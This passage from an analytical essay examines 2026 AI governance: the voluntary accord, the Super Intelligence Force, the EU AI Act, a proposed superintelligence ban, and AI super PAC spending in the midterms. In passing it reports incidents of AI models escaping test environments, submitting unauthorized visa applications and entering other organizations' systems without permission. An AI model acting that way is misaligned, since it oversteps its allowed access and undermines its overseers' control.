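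The accord has more substance. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and release the most advanced models:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
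- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently.
- A committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

Many of the accord's measures are ones a safety researcher might demand. California's legislature had tried to require the outside audit in SB 1047, then left it out of SB 53. But the accord's measures are voluntary. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord has no penalties or timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting without signing. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

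The safety camp therefore influenced what the companies promised, but the promises were voluntary, as the accelerationists preferred. Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump also backed more data centers that day (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*), although local campaigners opposed them.

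The Force has no statutory authority and no budget. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official; and Scott Kupor, the former a16z partner who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

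At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted a charter that started a 120-day period, ending about February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks to computer systems and infrastructure, risks from biology and other technologies with military uses, and risks from models that people cannot control or hold anyone accountable for. The third is close to safety researchers' main worry. But the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

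That week the Force's leaders dealt with their first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early. The Force itself cannot punish a company that fails to report, but some of its members can use their own agencies' powers. Ferguson's FTC, for example, was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that had escaped their test environments.

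Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write and enforce standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a body of this kind for stockbrokers. That body has power because federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join it. AI companies could leave an AI body unless Congress passed a similar law.

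### Europe's AI Act

The European Union has the most extensive binding AI law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT or PauseAI existed, so today's protest groups cannot have put it on the agenda. Safety advocates had more influence on its text. The Future of Life Institute lobbied early for the Act to cover general-purpose models, which the original proposal had largely left out, and ChatGPT then made that gap obvious.

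In late 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the proposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models with codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising AI companies to protect. The final law kept binding duties, with extra ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it was less strict than the European Parliament had wanted.

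The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. Companies and several governments complained that they were not ready, and the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027 for most of these systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A statute is harder to cancel than Biden's order, but companies can still gain a lot by getting legislators to postpone it.

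### Can a proposed ban help smaller proposals?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show warning signs listed in the bill, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. The magazine argued in the same article that the original bill would criminalize AI systems that people already use.

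This may be a radical flank effect that comes from demands rather than tactics. Introducing a bill is a thoroughly respectable tactic, but the bill goes far beyond what most legislators would accept. Compared with it, a ban on one kind of research might look moderate and the FRONTIER Act's audits mild.

There is some reason to doubt that radical demands help moderate groups. Simpson and colleagues found that one group's radical demands did not significantly change how people saw a moderate group. Psychologists have found a stronger effect when the same person makes a large request and then a smaller one. In a 1975 experiment, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and about 17% agreed. When the researchers first asked for two years of weekly volunteering, which everybody refused, half agreed to the trip. In a second experiment,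 the large request did not increase agreement when a different person made the smaller one.

Casar is in the first position because he co-wrote the ban bill and then offered a narrower ban, while Trahan is in the second. If legislators respond like the students in Cialdini's study, the ban bill should help Casar's narrower ban more than it helps the FRONTIER Act. Wiener's retreat from SB 1047 to SB 53 fits the same pattern, although the expert report and SB 53's weaker text would also explain why Newsom signed it.

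Casar might have narrowed his demand for other reasons. Anthropic's disclosure had put recursive self-improvement in the news that November, and a ban on it is easier to define than a ban on superintelligence. The idea was also circulating before the election. Hashim and Irwin reported that in October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for banning both recursive self-improvement and superintelligence.

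To confirm a flank effect, researchers would need to find legislators who refused the smaller measure before September and accepted it afterwards, preferably saying that they wanted to prevent the larger one. Company records would be strong evidence of bargaining if they showed that lobbyists had stopped opposing compulsory audits and told their clients that the alternative was a ban. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they describe Casar's narrower ban to congressional staff, but tell only half of them about the original bill first. If both halves liked the narrower ban equally, its progress would need another explanation.

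### Incidents, progress and warnings from staff

Another explanation for the events of 2026 is that the technology itself frightened officials, who would have acted whatever the movements did. Hashim argues in his newsletter with Irwin that the year's incidents with rogue AI, and the backlash to them, made it untenable to override state laws without a federal standard. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that by mid-September, members of Congress were already showing a broader willingness to regulate AI development.

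The accord's wording supports this explanation. Companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents. Mascellino connects the promise to these disclosures. The accord does not call for the pause that PauseAI had demanded for three years.

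Warnings from inside the companies, including those from Jacob Coxon, Altman and Amodei, came at the same time. Officials may trust insiders more than protesters, because insiders know the systems and most stand to lose money by criticizing them.

Incidents explain the earlier decisions less well. Britain created its institute, California passed SB 53 and the Senate rejected the moratorium before any of the 2026 disclosures. Other events helped, including the release of ChatGPT and the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. But those suicides don't lead naturally to a law about catastrophic risk; someone had to draft such a law and find a legislator to sponsor it.

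Even in 2026, officials reacted differently to the incidents. Sanders responded with a ban, Trump with a voluntary accord and Trahan with a bill on audits and reporting, though all three had seen much the same news. Their parties and donors explain part of the difference, as do the proposals advocates had already brought to them. Audits and incident reports were available as policy options because safety groups had spent years arguing for them in Sacramento, Albany and elsewhere.

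The movements and the incidents are also connected. Safety researchers designed many of the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, and laws such as SB 53 make companies report some of it. A campaign can therefore win a reporting rule, and the resulting reports can then change policy more than the campaign could. It is unclear how many of the 2026 disclosures companies would have made without a legal duty or outside testers, and they have little reason to say.

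Comparing places would separate the effect of campaigns from the effect of incidents better than the American record can. Policymakers in London, Brussels and the state capitals all learned of the same incidents at about the same time. If governments facing strong campaigns acted sooner or went further than similar governments without them, the incidents alone could not explain the difference. Researchers would have to account for which party was in power and how much the local economy depends on AI companies.

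### The decisions compared

| Decision | Structure behind it | Stage of influence | How durable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Experts and think tanks with access to officials | Text, and some of the agenda | Trump revoked it within fifteen months |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, 2023 | Expert advisers inside government | Agenda and implementation | It survived a change of government but has no statutory powers |
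| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Formal advocacy groups working with a legislator | Agenda, text and the legislature's vote | Newsom vetoed it, but it led to SB 53 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | The same camp, with state-appointed experts and support from Anthropic | Agenda, text and passage | In force, though a federal law could override it |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Legislators and safety groups, with companies and the governor shaping the text | Agenda and passage | A statute, with the same exposure to federal law |
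| Senate vote on the moratorium, July 2025 | A loose cross-party coalition and state officials | Vote | Congress has passed no moratorium since, but its supporters keep trying |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Companies and investors with allies in the White House | Text | Depends mostly on the president |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | The same lobby and officials | Agenda and enforcement | A later president could revoke it, and courts could block parts of it |
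| Order on early access, June 2026 | Security officials, with industry changing the terms | Text | Depends on the president and on companies' cooperation |
| Accord and Super Intelligence Force, autumn 2026 | The White House and AI companies, using ideas from safety researchers | Agenda and the text of a voluntary promise | No penalties, budget or statutory authority |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | EU institutions, with lobbying by safety groups, companies and governments | Text and implementation | A statute, with some rules postponed |
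| Sanders and Casar's ban bill, 2026 | Members of Congress with a radical demand | Possibly the agenda | Congress has not passed it |

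## What the money and votes of the 2026 US midterms show

The Congress that meets in January 2027 may vote on whether federal rules should override state AI laws, and both sides of that argument tried to influence who was elected to it. Super PACs with a position on AI spent roughly $80 million on House and Senate races. In November the accelerationists lost most of the close races they entered, and every candidate the AI populists attacked lost. But Democrats did so well that many of these results probably had little to do with AI money.

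### Three networks

Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans fund Leading the Future in the hope of getting a single federal AI law. The group supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Its method comes from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how crypto companies built a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. Spending heavily to defeat a few candidates can make other politicians cautious, so such a group may influence races it never enters.

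Public First, which wants binding rules for AI developers, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It also has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that and later doubled its contribution. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the contribution on elections. Even so, Anthropic's money can pay for the group's lobbying, which frees other donors' money for campaigns.

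The AI populists' two groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, focus on defeating candidates, and they had much less money. Hashim and Irwin reported that by mid-October Guardrails had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported, and that Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending.

### How much they spent

Gage gives totals of $27.9 million for the accelerationists and $44.4 million for the safety and populist groups, using Transformer's tracker of federal filings up to November 6. The first figure is probably too low, because Hashim and Irwin had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million three weeks earlier, and a running total shouldn't fall. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), which uses the same federal filings, lists $27.9 million that the network spent supporting candidates and another $8.2 million opposing one,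 Alex Bores. Gage's total for the accelerationists therefore seems to leave out the spending against Bores.

Adding it brings the accelerationists' total to about $36 million and the total for all groups to about $80 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a similar total of $79 million from a separate tracker run by the technology critic Molly White. The safety and populist groups still spent more than the accelerationists.

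Leading the Future had announced far larger sums. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and by the following April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It spent $36 million on federal candidates and had just over $20 million left after the election. That leaves more than $40 million unaccounted for, even counting only the original $100 million.

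Some of the gap exists because the totals include only spending for or against candidates for federal office. They omit staff, polling, general advertising about AI, and spending on state elections, where super PACs on both sides were active (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Announced totals can also include promised donations. Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation, though it is unclear whether the network had already counted it.

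Transfers within the network don't explain the gap, although they make the accounts confusing. In the spring, Leading the Future gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). Adding these transfers to what the two arms spent would count the same money twice. The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Some of that money may have paid for advertisements already in the $36 million, so adding those two figures could also count money twice.

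Super PACs had to file another report by December 3. These reports should reveal more about late donations and leftover cash than about spending on candidates, because groups already had to disclose late advertising within a day or two. They also show the relative size of the AI groups' spending. MAGA Inc., Donald Trump's super PAC, spent about $471 million, according to *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026). That is nearly six times what all the AI groups combined spent on candidates.

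### The primaries and Alex Bores

Most of the AI money went into primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on them, and that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Spending early makes sense because in a district that always elects the same party, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress, and fewer people vote in it than in the general election.

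When CNBC counted, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates in primaries, of whom 25 had won and two had yet to face voters. This doesn't show that the money helped, because a group can get a record like this by backing candidates who were already likely to win.

The largest fight was over Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores, Leading the Future's main target, lost to Micah Lasher in June, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

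Bores's allies think the attack helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But $15 million of friendly advertising could also explain much of the rise. Bores made the more modest claim that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

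If the attack was meant to scare other politicians, it did not scare Lasher. According to Stan, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Who won in November

Gage's list of general-election results divides fairly neatly by party.

| Network and side taken | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, for Republicans in competitive races | None | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana's 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina's 1st) |
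| Leading the Future, for a Democrat in Florida's 25th | Jared Moskowitz | |
| Public First, for Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado's 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio's 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania's 7th), Scott Wiener (California's 11th) | None |
| Public First, for Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas's 35th), Rhett Marques (Alabama's 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida's 25th), Alex Mealer (Texas's 9th) |

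All five Democrats in the table won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Someone could have predicted 12 of the 13 results from the candidates' parties alone, without knowing which network had paid for what.

Leading the Future won one of the four competitive general-election races it entered, if Florida's 25th district counts as competitive. Gage says the network lost every competitive race, but Gage's account separates Moskowitz's victory in Florida from the network's wins in safe seats, and Public First thought the race worth entering on the other side. The network also spent $616,000 supporting Jay Feely, who lost in Arizona's 1st district in November. If any of that money went into the general election rather than his primary, the record is one in five.

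In the general election, the network spent the most on Graham. Stan reports that two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her, while Gage finds $3.2 million in federal records. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". An allied group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent smaller sums on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, who all lost.

Leading the Future did much better in safe seats, where it spent most of its general-election money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why this is weak evidence of its power. Industry super PACs spread fairly small amounts among candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards friendly politicians and raises the group's success rate. Fairshake, the main crypto network, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate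 was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were truly competitive. The AI super PACs likewise won every safe race they entered, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers.

Spending on a sure winner may still buy access, because a legislator who remembers the help might take a lobbyist's call. Election results can't show whether that happens.

The best evidence of Public First's influence is the victory of Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. San Francisco would have elected a Democrat anyway, so the national swing does not explain why it chose him. In October Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. But he was already a well-known state senator and might have won without the money. Ricketts, the only winning Republican Public First backed, also had help from the crypto industry, which spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

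### Eleven for eleven

The AI populists had the most impressive record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five candidates Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. Gage reports this as "11 for 11", but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total is ten different candidates.

Suppose each of the ten already had a 90% chance of losing and the results were independent of each other. The chance that all ten would lose without any help from the populists is

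0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35%

If each had an 80% chance of losing, it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

Election results are not independent, though, because a national swing affects many candidates at once. Suppose there was an even chance of a Democratic wave, and each target had a 95% chance of losing in a wave and a 65% chance otherwise. The average is still 80%, but the chance of a clean sweep rises to

0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.31, or 31%

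Given the wave, the chance of a perfect record under these assumptions was about 60%, so such a record is weak evidence that the populists' advertising worked.

Groups with no particular interest in AI had similar records. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) shows that WinSenate, which supports Democrats, spent $281.5 million in 11 races called by mid-November, all of it on the winning side. SLF PAC, its Republican counterpart, spent $345.1 million, only 3% of it on the winning side. Democrats also flipped more than 40 House seats, while the populists had targeted only seven Republican candidates for the House.

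The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat on Guardrails' list. A wave for his own party can't explain his defeat. His case is better evidence of the populists' influence than those of the nine Republicans, but one race isn't enough to separate the effect of their campaign from his opponent's strengths or his own weaknesses. A better test would compare the populists' targets with similar candidates they didn't target, in seats with similar past results. If the targets did consistently worse, the populists could claim some credit.

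### Data centers on the ballot

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry in 40. According to Fortune (2026), the average margin was 49 points, or about three votes to one. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Ohio had 21 of the data center measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while five other Ohio communities approved outright bans. The seven measures in Illinois included advisory questions, which don't bind officials. Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to its city charter.

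These places were not a random sample of the country, because people are more likely to put a ban on the ballot where a developer has proposed a project or where opposition is already strong. But opposition extended beyond those towns, at least in Ohio. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

A ballot measure also lets people vote on an issue without voting for the other party. A Republican who dislikes a proposed data center can vote against it and still support every Republican on the ballot. In a race for Congress, the same person would have to weigh data centers against taxes, immigration, abortion and everything else that separates the candidates.

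In *A generative election*, the critic Brian Merchant celebrated the results as a victory for people united in opposition to the technology industry (Merchant 2026). The measures concerned only data centers, so the results show that these people were united on that issue, but not that they opposed the industry as a whole.

### Did AI change how people voted?

Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Gage paraphrases the question, and its exact wording could matter a good deal. The figure also combines AI and data centers, so it may include many people who were thinking only about their electricity bills. Voters can call several issues major factors, and a committed Democrat who worries about AI would have voted for a Democrat anyway.

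Another poll gives a different impression. In June, Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, but it still ranked only 29th, according to Rogelberg (2026). Both results can be right, because the incidents with rogue AI over the summer may have raised AI's rank by November, and an issue can matter to most people even if they rank many others above it.

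Democratic campaigns evidently thought that talking about holding technology companies to account would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertising on this theme in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, compared with two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. One of the new advertisements attacked Buckhout for having the support of an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the industry, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for this message unless their own testing had shown that it worked. The advertising is reasonable evidence of what campaigns expected, but not of how many votes they gained, and campaigns often copy each other.

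Ohio's Senate race is one of the contests where AI more likely mattered. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, made data centers a central part of his campaign and called Husted "the face of data centers". Brown won on the same day that many Ohio communities voted on data center bans. But he was a former senator running in a Democratic wave, and the crypto industry had spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, which gave him another rich industry to campaign against. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races. That opposition may have added to Democratic margins in some of them, but there is little evidence that AI decided many federal contests.

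### Committees, towns and open labels

All three networks said after the election that they would continue. Leading the Future told Politico that "2028 will show who actually cares". Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might", which is much truer of the Democrats his group backed than of the Republicans. Guardrails repeated that its aim was to make AI money "politically toxic". The next campaign will be a better test of whether that money is toxic, because candidates can now refuse the industry's help before anyone attacks them for accepting it.

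Formal ownership let these networks raise millions and choose where to spend the money. Leading the Future could cut back after the Bores primary and save funds for another election. But committees must put their names on their advertisements and report their spending, so opponents could tell voters who was helping Buckhout. The size of the fund could not make up for a bad year for Republicans, and there is no sign that choosing targets carefully made much difference either.

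Local campaigns had the clearest success, and they didn't need a national leader to coordinate them. They could ask voters for exactly what they wanted, and in many places the result was binding. Their success depended on raising a question that a town could decide, and towns can't decide how AI models are tested.

The election barely tested labels that anyone can use, such as e/acc, because no e/acc committee has a record of wins and losses and an accelerationist could vote for either party. Attacks on Big Tech and data centers spread more easily, and Democrats used them to talk about living costs, health insurance, children and the dangers of AI. Winning on a promise of lower electricity bills does not commit a new member of Congress to safety testing.
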